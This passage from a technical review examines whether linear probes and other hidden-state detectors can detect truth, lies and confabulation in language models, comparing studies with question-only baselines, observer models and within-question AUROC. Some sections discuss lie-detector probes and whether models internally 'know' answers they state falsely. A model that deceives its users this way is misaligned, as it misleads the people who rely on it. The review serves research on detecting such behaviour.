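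The joint probe could succeed even if the model had no general notion of truth, so its success is only limited evidence for one. Suppose one direction separates true from false statements about cities and is constant across statements about ethics, while another separates true from false statements about ethics and is constant across those about cities. Their sum would separate true from false statements in both domains, even though the model represents nothing that the two share. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B, most of the narrow directions slightly raised its preference for right answers to factual questions, while the general direction slightly lowered it.

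They also offer a way to predict which probes will carry over. For two probe directions a and b, they compute

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. Across pairs of datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine of the angle between the directions. The formula is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. One of the two probes comes from the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so a probe whose scores agree with it will almost inevitably do well too. The result is more useful as a warning about the ordinary cosine, because two directions can be far apart in a space of 8,192 dimensions and still give nearly the same scores.

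### Falsehoods told in character

A truth probe might also detect whether an answer fits the instructions or the role that the model is playing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes for this. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. They kept only questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and falsely in character, which left 8,916 answers.

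This version of the test has a confound, because every false answer follows a character prompt and every true one follows the assistant prompt. A second version was therefore also run, with both answers placed after the same character prompt. Three smaller tests each put truth in conflict with one other property. In the likelihood test, earlier rounds of a game had rewarded wrong answers, which made another wrong answer more probable. In the belief test, the prompt described a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13. In the compliance test, the prompt required square brackets, but the right answer to 7 + 6 was written as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

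The table gives AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B for some of the probes. Here a high AUROC means that the probe ranks true answers above false ones.

| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood test | Belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written facts, as bare sentences | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Written facts, in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
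| Facts after orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two rows use Marks and Tegmark's city and Spanish datasets, including the negated versions. These probes passed the likelihood test, which agrees with the original check. In the compliance test, they nearly always ranked a wrong answer that followed the instruction above a right answer that didn't. The other earlier probes also favoured the compliant answer, except for one that had its sign reversed, though one did so only mildly (AUROC 0.393). This matters for confabulation because a made-up answer usually follows the instruction. A model asked for a city names a city, and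 a probe that responds to compliance may rate that answer as true.

The new probe's training data is similar to the second row's, but adds prompts that order the model to give the wrong answer to some questions about chemical symbols. The training set includes both false answers that follow this order and true answers that disobey it. von Klinski and colleagues point out that the probe's perfect scores on the three small tests are unsurprising, since they designed the training data to break those links. Its score of 0.976 under the shared character prompt is better evidence, because its training data included no characters. The researchers still expect to find more confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three small tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt.

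### When the probe and the output disagree

Researchers sometimes take a probe's success as a sign that the model represents the truth internally but outputs something else. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined this claim using two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared each model's output probabilities with the predictions of a linear probe on its final hidden state, using yes-or-no search questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false assertions (CREAK). For example, when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, a model may assign a high probability to "yes" while the probe predicts "no".

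The probes were more accurate than the models' outputs in every comparison, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, accuracy was 61.8% for the output and 62.5% for the probe on BoolQ, 84.1% and 88.6% on SciQ, and 50.4% and 71.0% on CREAK. Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the output were. They call a disagreement deception if the output is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right, and confabulation if the output is confidently wrong and the probe is unsure. A third class, heterogeneity, covers disagreements that arise because the probe and the output are each better on different questions.

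Most disagreements fell into the last two classes. The probes were also better calibrated, meaning that answers they gave a 70% chance of being right were right about 70% of the time. Better calibration on uncertain answers often accounts for the probe's advantage. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 95% and the probe gives it 48%, the probe counts as correct, but this is little evidence that the model has a hidden belief in the truth.

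Only CREAK had many cases of apparent deception. The models' outputs on it were barely better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues, who used a single prompt format, thought a better one would probably change the result. The probe also had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, its outputs outperformed the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but did worse by 1.7 on BoolQ.

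"Confabulation" here refers to a pattern of confidence, not to how the model produced the answer, so it excludes lucky guesses and can include misconceptions retrieved from memory. Still, the results are a reason to read an uncertain probe output as a sign that the model lacks the fact rather than that it is withholding it.

### Claims about things the model has never seen

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes one reason a model trained to predict text might learn to separate true from false statements. It studies a one-layer model trained on artificial text in which true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so recognising a false statement helps the model predict what follows. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false. If large models learn in a similar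 way, their truth encoding depends on stored facts, and it is unclear how they would encode a claim about which they have stored nothing.

A sentence such as "The city of Palembang is located in the Dominican Republic" both fails to match what a model has stored and conflicts with it. A probe could rely on either property, and the usual datasets can't show which, because every false sentence about a familiar subject has both. The difference matters for a confabulated answer, because the model has nothing stored for it to match or conflict with. A probe that detects a missing match would flag the answer, but one that detects conflict would not.

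Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 open models on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates," and statements from well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. They trained a linear probe to separate true statements from all others, then relabelled one of these groups as true, retrained the probe and counted how many of its classifications of the test statements changed. The models' hidden states stayed the same throughout, so the changes show how sensitive the probe is to its labels, not any change in the models.

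| Domain | True statements | Invented statements | Verdicts changed | Fictional statements | Verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City locations | 2,768 | 1,752 | 4.8% | 700 | 1.1% |
| Medical uses | 2,961 | 1,000 | 12.2% | 804 | 1.3% |
| Word definitions | 2,469 | 3,500 | 40.6% | 2,448 | 8.2% |

The 8.2% appears to be a mistake, since the published counts give 9.0%. In a control, relabelling random noise as true changed 7.3% of the verdicts on word definitions, so fiction had little more effect on them than noise did. After the invented words were relabelled, the second probe rejected 47% of the definitions that the first had accepted.

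Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. The hidden states for fiction form a separate cluster, so a probe's boundary can shift to put that cluster on the other side without disturbing much else. Invented statements lie close to both the true and the false ones. Part of the 40.6% may arise simply because the relabelled invented definitions outnumbered the true ones. That imbalance can't explain the medical result, where the two groups were of similar size and the invented statements still changed about nine times as many verdicts. However, fiction also differs from fact in style, and its names have different letter patterns from real names, which the invented names closely imitate. The comparison therefore doesn't completely isolate familiarity.

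If the invented statements are labelled as not true, the probe has to detect agreement with what the model has learned. If they are labelled as true, it has to detect conflict instead. The probe classified statements about cities nearly the same way under both labellings, but its results for word definitions depended on which was used. A truth probe's output for a claim about something unfamiliar may therefore depend on how the researcher labelled such claims in training, or on whether the training set included any. Marks and Tegmark deliberately left them out of their datasets.

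### Statements the model wrote

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, moved in steps from written sentences towards a model's own answers. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with the same small neural network and got nearly the same result, an average accuracy of 83% on Llama 2-7b. They objected that many of the false sentences were absurd, such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion." A model is unlikely to write such a sentence, so detecting it is weak evidence that the method can detect real errors.

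They next used the model's own probabilities to select the false sentences. For each true sentence, they listed the wrong values that could fill the same slot and computed the perplexity of each resulting sentence, a measure of how improbable the text is under the model. They sampled only from sentences with a perplexity less than 10% above that of the true sentence, and they dropped facts for which the true version was not among the most probable. Average accuracy fell to 74% for a classifier trained on the original sentences and 77% for one trained on the new ones. The false sentences were now often more probable than the true ones, so plausibility can't explain the remaining accuracy. The second classifier's accuracy varied widely by topic, with 93% on cities and 63% on animals.

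The last step used answers that the model had generated. Servedio and colleagues asked each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept only questions that the model got right about half the time. They trained the classifier on answers to questions from 13 of 14 quiz websites and tested it on the remaining one. Its average accuracy was 59% for Llama 2-7b at the same layer and at most 58% for OPT-6.7b. Guessing would give about 50%. Choosing a better threshold didn't help. Because the classifier was trained on the models' own answers, its low accuracy isn't just a failure to carry over from written sentences.

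This is the most relevant evidence on whether the truth direction helps with confabulation, and it is discouraging. But the 77% and 59% results differ in more than authorship. The trivia questions cover a far wider range of subjects than the templates do. Keeping only half-right questions also made the test stricter than most, because a classifier could no longer benefit from recognising hard questions. Both models are small and old, and probes on larger models carried over better in Marks and Tegmark's tests.

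A model that gets one of the selected questions right five times out of ten may have stored the fact and retrieve it only sometimes, as Servedio and colleagues assume, or it may be guessing between two plausible answers. If it is guessing, its right answers are as fabricated as its wrong ones, so a perfect fabrication probe would give all ten the same score and do no better than chance on this test. The 59% is therefore evidence against using these hidden states to detect false answers, but it can't show how well a probe would detect fabricated ones. Measuring that would require labels for whether the model retrieved each answer, and Servedio and colleagues labelled only whether it was right.

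## Predictions made without access to the model that answers

Most probe studies, unlike the one by Servedio and colleagues, use question sets on which a probe can score well by recognising hard questions. To measure how much this helps, researchers can train a baseline on the same right and wrong labels, giving it only the questions and no access to the model that answers. If this baseline predicts the model's errors as well as the probe does, the probe's score is no evidence that it detects anything specific to the model, such as whether the model has stored the fact. But that doesn't prove that the probe uses only information about the question. Models tend to store facts that their training text repeats often, so the baseline can predict much of what a model has stored, and a probe that really detected stored facts would often agree with it.

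### Estimating what the question gives away

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, turned this comparison into a measure, the Approximate Question-side Effect (AQE). They divide the information in a hidden state into question-side and model-side information. Question-side information, such as the topic, would be the same for any model that read the question. Model-side information is specific to one model, such as whether it has the fact it needs. They count only the use of model-side information as self-awareness, but a probe receives both.

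To separate them, they first had LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct answer each question and marked the reply right or wrong. They trained a probe to predict that mark from the hidden state at the position where the answer begins. Next, they passed the same questions through sBERT, a sentence encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, which turns a text into a vector. A second classifier of the same design learned to predict from this vector whether LLaMA was right. Its score is the AQE, and they subtract it from the probe's:

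model-side contribution ≈ AUROC(probe) − AUROC(outsider)

The method assumes that sBERT represents simple properties such as topic about as well as LLaMA does. It also assumes that sBERT is too small to store much knowledge, so what it does store has no bearing on what LLaMA stores.

Seo and colleagues describe three main shortcuts that a predictor can use without access to the model. The first comes from incomplete answer labels. In ParaRel, a collection of simple factual questions, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong. If many questions about people's fields have this fault, a predictor can learn to predict a wrong mark for all of them. Mintaka, another question set, avoids the problem by including details that leave only one possible answer.

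The second shortcut is topic, which works as in the two-topic example. On ParaRel, LLaMA's success rate was close to 0 or 1 for many topics. Seo and colleagues imagine a model that does poorly on history questions but can answer those about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that relies on topic would predict that the model fails on the Lincoln questions too.

The third is question type. Guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, but far fewer open questions. LLaMA answered 73% of Mintaka's yes-or-no questions correctly and 40% of those that asked for a number. Seo and colleagues also mention questions whose answers change over time, such as Barack Obama's age. They suspect that other shortcuts remain undiscovered, so they wanted to estimate the total effect instead of listing faults to remove one at a time.

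The predictor without access to the model had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on the six datasets Seo and colleagues tested. It did best on ParaRel, which has 25,133 questions in 31 groups. Seo and colleagues call these groups domains, though at least some are kinds of fact, such as field of work, more than everyday topics. In the original setup, training and test questions come from the same 15 groups. A second version takes the test questions from the other 16, so a predictor can't learn in training which of the test groups the model does badly on. The table compares the two versions and includes two other datasets. The Explain dataset has prompts that call for long answers, such as "Please give me an explanation about 'Simone Biles'."

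| Dataset | Topics in training and test | Probe | Outsider | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | Shared | 0.888 | 0.826 | 6.2 |
| ParaRel | Separate | 0.703 | 0.576 | 12.8 |
| Mintaka | Shared | 0.771 | 0.667 | 10.4 |
| Mintaka, without yes-or-no and numerical questions | Separate | 0.728 | 0.616 | 11.2 |
| Explain | Shared | 0.847 | 0.694 | 15.3 |
| Explain | Separate | 0.686 | 0.619 | 6.7 |

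One point is 0.01 AUROC, and the gaps are calculated from unrounded scores. The published gap for the first Mintaka row is 8.5, which doesn't match the published scores.

On ParaRel with shared topics, the probe scored 0.888, which is 38.8 points better than guessing, but a classifier with no access to LLaMA was already 32.6 points better than guessing. Without that comparison, the probe's score could be mistaken for evidence that it detects missing knowledge very well. When the topics were separate, the probe lost 18 points and the classifier lost 25, so the gap between them widened. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more information from the model when the question itself is less informative. The ParaRel results fit that conclusion, but the gap hardly changed on Mintaka and fell by more than half on Explain.

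### Whether the scores can be subtracted

The subtraction treats AUROCs as amounts that add up, which they don't. An AUROC can't exceed 1, so a useful new signal adds fewer points to a score of 0.83 than to a score of 0.58. A simple model gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that the question-side and model-side signals are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, that their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and that the probe combines them as well as possible. Write z for the point on a standard bell curve that has a share of the curve equal to the AUROC below it. The squares of these values then add:

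z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

For ParaRel with shared topics, z is 1.214 for the probe and 0.939 for the outsider. The squares differ by 0.592, so z for the model-side signal is 0.769, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.78. With separate topics, z is 0.534 for the probe and 0.190 for the outsider. The squares differ by 0.249, so z for the model-side signal is 0.499 and the AUROC is 0.69. Adding the published gaps to 0.5 would instead give AUROCs of 0.56 with shared topics and 0.63 with separate topics.

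The same four scores therefore show the model-side signal growing under one rule and shrinking under the other. The bell-curve model is only an illustration, since real signals overlap and no probe combines them perfectly. But it shows that a gap of 6.2 points near the top of the scale can reflect a fairly strong signal, and that the wider gap after the topics were separated may be an effect of the scale.

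Seo and colleagues present their subtraction as a special case of Shapley analysis, which divides a joint result among its contributors. With two contributors, a full Shapley value averages over both orders of adding them, so it also needs the score for model-side information alone, which researchers can't measure directly. The subtraction uses only one order and therefore attributes to the question everything the two kinds of information share.

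That overlap could be large, because the encoder's vector may reflect how common a name is. For example, it could reflect that Marie Curie's name appears often in text without encoding when she was born. If so, the AQE counts familiarity as question-side information, along with topic and question type. Subtracting the AQE then also removes part of the model's knowledge, as other controls for familiarity do.

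The encoder can also err in the opposite direction. A small encoder will probably miss some clues that a large model represents well, such as that a question requires combining two obscure facts. Any capable reader could find these clues in the question, yet they would stay in the gap and look like self-knowledge. It is safest to treat the AQE as a minimum, since a better outside predictor might score higher.

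The probe in these experiments was also nonlinear. Its three layers reduced the 4,096 entries of the hidden state to 100 numbers, then 30, then one. Such a probe can detect combinations of entries that a linear probe would miss, and it may rely on shortcuts more or less than a linear probe does. The ParaRel result is therefore a good reason to compare any probe with a predictor that has no access to the model, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for linear probes.

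Seo and colleagues also tested a much simpler signal from LLaMA itself. They told it to answer in one word, then averaged the probabilities of its most likely first tokens. This average can hold little information about the topic. On ParaRel with shared topics, it reached an AUROC of 0.692, against the probe's 0.888. With separate topics, it beat the probe by 0.731 to 0.703, so the model's output held useful information that the probe, trained on thousands of entries, didn't carry over to new topics. On the long answers of Explain, also with separate topics, the probe did better, scoring 0.686 against 0.623.

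### A direction trained on trivia

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did use linear probes and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model generated anything. Their in-advance correctness direction, like Marks and Tegmark's direction, is the difference between two averages, here the average hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. They trained the direction on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, then tested it on five other question sets without retraining.

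Their predictor, which had no access to the answering models, was stronger than sBERT. It used an OpenAI embedding model to turn each question into 3,072 numbers, and a logistic regression trained on the trivia questions to predict which ones each model would get right. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test set | Example | Direction | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
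| TriviaQA | The collective name of the four holy books of Hinduism | 0.734 to 0.826 | 0.759 to 0.852 |
| Notable people | The year Thabo Mbeki was born | 0.680 to 0.825 | 0.583 to 0.723 |
| Cities | The country Hungerford is in | 0.732 to 0.880 | 0.663 to 0.710 |
| Short arithmetic | 5 plus 2 | 0.782 to 0.858 | 0.337 to 0.528 |
| Olympic medals | The country that won the men's team gymnastics in 1948 | 0.586 to 0.770 | 0.568 to 0.638 |
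| GSM8K | A word problem about selling clips in April and May | 0.499 to 0.601 | 0.558 to 0.598 |

On trivia itself, the predictor without access to the answering model scored higher than the direction for five of the six models. A more flexible predictor, built from decision trees and also without access, scored higher for all six, with AUROCs from 0.834 to 0.898. The direction's score on trivia is therefore no evidence that it detects information available only inside the model.

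The evidence for the direction comes from the other test sets. The direction predicted errors better than the outsider did for every model on notable people, cities and short arithmetic, and for every model except Qwen 2.5 7B on medals. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage, which usually predicted errors less well than the direction did. For Llama 3.3 70B on short arithmetic, however, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913 and the direction 0.835.

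They infer that the outsider had learned accidental features of trivia questions, while the direction had found a real signal of the model's competence. This agrees with the ParaRel result, where the outsider's performance also fell more than the probe's when the topics changed. But the two predictors differed in method as well as input. The direction is a difference of averages, whereas the outsiders were a logistic regression and a set of decision trees, both of which fit the training data more closely. The trees did better than the logistic regression on trivia and worse on people, cities and medals for every model. Closer fitting to trivia may therefore have made the outsiders transfer less well, regardless of what information the embeddings held. A difference of averages computed on the embeddings would have been a fairer comparison.

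Even if the advantage is real, it needn't come from knowledge of the specific fact. For Mistral 7B, the highest-scoring right answers about notable people included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while the lowest-scoring included those of the actor Jim Carter and the film-maker David Keith. Questions to which a model replied "I don't know" tended to lie at the low end of the direction, below questions it answered wrongly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore suggest that the direction could measure confidence. It could equally measure familiarity, because trivia subjects, cities and notable people all vary in fame. Transfer between these sets is good evidence that the direction doesn't just measure topic or question format, but a direction that measured familiarity could also transfer.

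### Where the trivia direction failed

The direction was close to useless on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. For Llama 3.3 70B, otherwise one of the best cases, the AUROC was 0.499. More training data didn't help, though as few as 160 trivia questions had given good results elsewhere. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may check recalled facts and arithmetic reasoning in different ways. Yet the direction worked well on questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so numbers alone don't explain the failure. A word problem takes several steps, and the model hasn't written any of them at the last token of the question, so many of the errors may arise later. This can't be the whole explanation, because directions trained on GSM8K itself did better, which means the states held some information that the trivia direction missed.

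Prediction partly failed on questions about medals, with an AUROC of 0.770 for the 70-billion-parameter model and between 0.586 and 0.680 for the others. A medal question names a sport, an event and a year, and the model may be familiar with all three without having stored who won. A probe that detected familiarity would do badly on such questions, but so would a weak probe for stored facts.

Transfer also depended on the training set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a separate direction on each set and found that most directions from the smaller sets were nearly at right angles to each other. The main exceptions were the directions for cities and notable people, which were also closer to the TriviaQA direction. They conclude that some directions captured cues specific to one dataset. TriviaQA covers many subjects, so a cue that works for only one subject has less influence on the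 average.

Flagging answers in practice requires a threshold, but AUROC measures only ranking, and a threshold chosen on trivia often didn't suit the new questions. For Ministral 8B, the trivia direction put the city questions in roughly the right order, with an AUROC of 0.840. However, their scores had shifted as a group, so only 50% were classified correctly with the trivia threshold. Training on cities instead raised this to 77%.

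### One model reading another's claims

A language model's hidden states hold far more information than a sentence embedding, so an outside source of equally rich information would be another language model. In an observer design, researchers pass text written by one model (the generator) through a second model (the observer) and train the probe on the observer's hidden states. The observer's input usually includes the answer as well as the question, so the probe can also use clues in the answer's wording.

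Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, tested this on long answers. They had models write up to 512 tokens about a person or topic, then used GPT-4o mini to split each text into single claims, such as "Alexander Vovin was a fellow of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences." They passed each claim by itself through a model and trained a probe, either a logistic regression or a set of decision trees, to predict whether it was true. They trained on claims about many topics, labelled using web searches, and tested on claims from 30 biographies per model, labelled using Wikipedia.

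| Llama model that reads the claims | AUROC on its own claims | AUROC on claims by the 405-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 0.726 | 0.700 |
| 8 billion | 0.741 | 0.767 |
| 70 billion | 0.745 | 0.773 |
| 405 billion | 0.758 | 0.758 |

Each score has a margin of error of about 0.01, so the difference between 0.767 and 0.758 may be due to chance. Still, the largest model's hidden states were not visibly better for judging its own claims than the hidden states of a model a fiftieth its size. The probe on the 8-billion-parameter model also worked to some extent on text from closed models, with AUROCs of 0.732 for InstructGPT, 0.698 for ChatGPT and 0.628 for Perplexity AI.

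This counts against a self-knowledge reading because the observer's hidden states can't contain a record of whether the 405-billion-parameter generator retrieved a claim from memory or made it up. The observer is a different model and has only the text and what it learned in its own training. If that is enough for an AUROC of 0.767, the same kind of information could also account for the 0.758 obtained from the generator's own states.

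A probe on an observer model may predict another model's errors by detecting whether a claim agrees with facts the observer has stored, as a truth probe would. Or it may detect which people are obscure and which kinds of claim tend to be wrong. Han and colleagues pooled all the claims, so a probe could do better by giving lower scores to every claim about a little-known scholar.

A third possibility, less damaging to the self-knowledge reading, is that the probe detects gaps in the observer's own knowledge. Models trained on similar text lack many of the same facts, so these gaps help predict the generator's. Such a probe would measure knowledge possession, but in the observer rather than the generator. Han and colleagues similarly suggest that overlapping training data leads models to represent facts in similar ways. Researchers could test this possibility by comparing the generator and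 observer on facts that only one of them has learned. Kadavath and colleagues did something similar with two models trained on different text, and found only a modest difference in favour of each model's own questions.

The experiment was also a weak test of whether the generator's hidden states contain information unavailable to an observer. GPT-4o mini had separated and reworded the claims, and the generator then processed each one without the passage it came from. The experiment did not test the generator's hidden states while it was writing the biography. Those states might contain traces of fabrication, so a probe that runs during generation might still have an advantage over an observer.

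### Finding where an error begins

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, came closer to testing this, because their classifiers went through the answer token by token to find the token where a false passage begins. Most of their observers were more capable than the model they observed, which could by itself explain an advantage. As a control, they used SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters) as the observer for answers by Mistral (7 billion).

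The best classifier on SmolLM2's states scored 0.242 for area under the precision-recall curve, against 0.221 for the best on Mistral's own states. Random guessing scores about 0.005, the proportion of tokens that begin a false passage. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really begin a false passage, and recall is the share of such tokens that the classifier flags.

This evidence for the title's suggestion is very thin. The test set contained 57 tokens that began a false passage, and Gupta and Buscaldi trained each classifier only once. The observer's states did better with three of the five types of classifier, but Mistral's own states did better with the two simplest, by 0.172 to 0.130 and by 0.205 to 0.193. Even the simplest classifier was a five-layer network, so none was a linear probe. Gupta and Buscaldi call the results preliminary, and claim only that a generator's own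 states don't set the upper limit for this task.

A classifier that mainly detected token type could also produce such scores, because false passages in factual answers probably often begin at a name, a date or a number. A control would compare its scores for true and false names at similar points in the sentence.

### When the source text is in the prompt

Mistral's answers came from RAGTruth, a collection of errors that models made when answering from passages they were given. A reader who has those passages can check the answer against them, so the task is quite different from judging an answer that a model gave from memory.

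In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) studied this case with a linear observer probe. They gave models from Google's Gemma 2 family a news article followed by a summary and trained the probe on the hidden state at the final full stop. A GPT-4.1 model had written a sentence faithful to the article for half the examples and inserted a made-up detail for the other half. They also built ContraTales, a set of short stories whose last sentence contradicts something established earlier, such as a bald character going for a haircut.

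The probes' scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The probe reached 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news articles, and probes trained on one set worked well on the other. On ContraTales, it reached 0.75 with the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.84 with the 27-billion-parameter one. The 0.75 is only modestly better than calling every ending false, which would score 0.67 if half the endings are false. A measure of word overlap with the story scored 0.66.

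An observer's success on this task doesn't count against self-knowledge the way Han and colleagues' result does. Whether the article supports a sentence depends only on the two texts, and the observer has both, so there was no reason to expect the writing model's internal states to be a better guide. When a model answers a question from memory, any support for the answer lies in what that model has stored, which the observer can't inspect.

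For the same reason, the high scores are not evidence that a linear probe can detect confabulation in answers from memory. GPT-4.1 had followed an instruction to insert a false detail, which is a different process from filling a gap in its knowledge. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that sentences written on instruction may share patterns that real errors lack, and that they didn't test errors that add outside information the source can't confirm.

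They also ran one probe over a million stretches of ordinary text to see what it responded to. The stretches it rated least like hallucinations consistently contained repetition, such as copied phrases, quoted messages and formulaic religious or technical language. Adding the probe's direction to a generator changed both how much it repeated itself and how often it hallucinated. The probe may therefore partly detect how closely a sentence repeats earlier text. Repetition is a useful clue when a faithful summary reuses the words of its article, but a model answering from memory has no article to repeat.

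## Answers to the same question, and clues in their wording

An outside predictor only estimates how much a probe gains from the question, so a subtraction such as the AQE is only as accurate as that predictor. A more direct control is to have the model answer each question several times, then compare its right and wrong answers to the same question. The topic, the names in the question and the requested format are then the same for both, so a probe can't use them to tell right answers from wrong ones.

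For a question with R right answers and W wrong ones, the score is

within-question AUROC = (pairs in which the wrong answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (R × W)

Researchers usually average this over questions. A question that the model always gets right, or always gets wrong, has no pairs and drops out.

Besides removing confounds, this control hides whether a probe detects stored knowledge. Whether the model has stored a fact doesn't change from one answer to the next, so a probe that detected this perfectly would give every answer to a question the same score, and its within-question AUROC would be exactly 0.5. A low AUROC is therefore evidence against the claim that a probe detects correctness, but not against the claim that it detects missing knowledge. The control also excludes questions the model always gets wrong. If a model gets Brenda Johnston's birthplace wrong every time,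 the test leaves out one of the clearest kinds of confabulation. The remaining questions are those the model sometimes gets right, either because its recall is unreliable or because it is guessing, as may have happened with the trivia that Servedio and colleagues selected.

### How the pooled score divides

An ordinary AUROC pools all the answers and compares every wrong one with every right one. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two questions and ten answers to each. The model gets nine answers right on the easy question and one on the hard question. Suppose a predictor of errors gives every answer to the hard question a high score and every answer to the easy one a low score.

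| Pairs | Number | Points | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question | 18 | 9 | 0.50 |
| Different questions | 82 | 81 | 0.99 |
| All | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.90, although the predictor can't tell a right answer from a wrong one on either question. In general, if N is the number of pairs of each kind and A is the AUROC among them,

pooled AUROC = (N(same) × A(same) + N(different) × A(different)) / (N(same) + N(different))

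The share of same-question pairs shrinks as more questions are added to the test set. With 100 questions, each with five right and five wrong answers, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Only 100 × 25 = 2,500 of them, or 1%, compare answers to the same question.

Zhou and colleagues found about this proportion in practice. They had five reasoning models answer competition mathematics problems and graduate-level science questions many times each. They didn't train probes or use hidden states. Instead, they measured how certain the model's output was, for example by the gap in log probability between the most likely next token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the whole response. With this measure, the average AUROC was 0.583 for answers to the same question, 0.801 for answers to different questions and 0.799 for all pairs together. On average,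 99.05% of the pairs compared different questions. (Counting each question equally, instead of each pair, gives a within-question AUROC of 0.615.)

The pooled score therefore barely reflects how well the measure separates right from wrong answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters here. If the measure had separated them perfectly and nothing else had changed, the pooled AUROC would have been about 0.803 instead of 0.799, according to the formula.

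Part of the difference between 0.583 and 0.801 comes from questions that a model always or never gets right. Zhou and colleagues also tested how well a question's average certainty predicted the model's success rate on it, using a measure that, like the AUROC, gives 0.5 for guessing. The result was 0.740 over all questions, but fell to 0.666 over the 865 of 1,290 model-question pairs that had both right and wrong answers. On those pairs, the advantage over the within-question score was no longer statistically clear.

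The two kinds of information also appear at different times. Certainty over the first tokens of a response already helped rank questions by difficulty, but it was close to useless for ranking answers to the same question. Certainty near the end ranked those answers better, and certainty over the final answer alone reached an average within-question AUROC of 0.633. This fits the fact that probes applied at the end of the question can't rank answers to it, because the model hasn't started to write them.

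### Three detectors tested both ways

Hidden states might hold more information about individual answers than output certainty does. Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, tested three detectors that use hidden states, none of which is a linear probe. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B give ten answers to each question. Two of the detectors, HARP and ACT-ViT, came from earlier work. HARP projects each answer token's final-layer state onto a set of directions and passes the result through a small neural network. ACT-ViT applies a small transformer to states from many layers and tokens. Their own detector, LOTUS, summarises the states across an answer's tokens in nine middle layers and compresses the summaries to 896 numbers, which a set of 200 decision trees then classifies.

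| Model and question set | HARP, pooled | HARP, within | ACT-ViT, pooled | ACT-ViT, within | LOTUS, pooled | LOTUS, within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, TruthfulQA | 0.775 | 0.678 | 0.854 | 0.785 | 0.878 | 0.821 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA | 0.796 | 0.678 | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.892 | 0.827 |
| Qwen, TyDiQA-GP | 0.799 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.819 | 0.879 | 0.881 |
| Llama, TyDiQA-GP | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.805 | 0.825 | 0.813 |

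On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, every detector did worse within questions, by 6 to 12 points. HARP lost the most, so more of its pooled score came from recognising which questions the model tends to get wrong. But all the within-question scores are well above 0.5, which topic and question familiarity can't explain. (The HARP score on Llama is the least certain, with a standard deviation of 8 points over five runs.)

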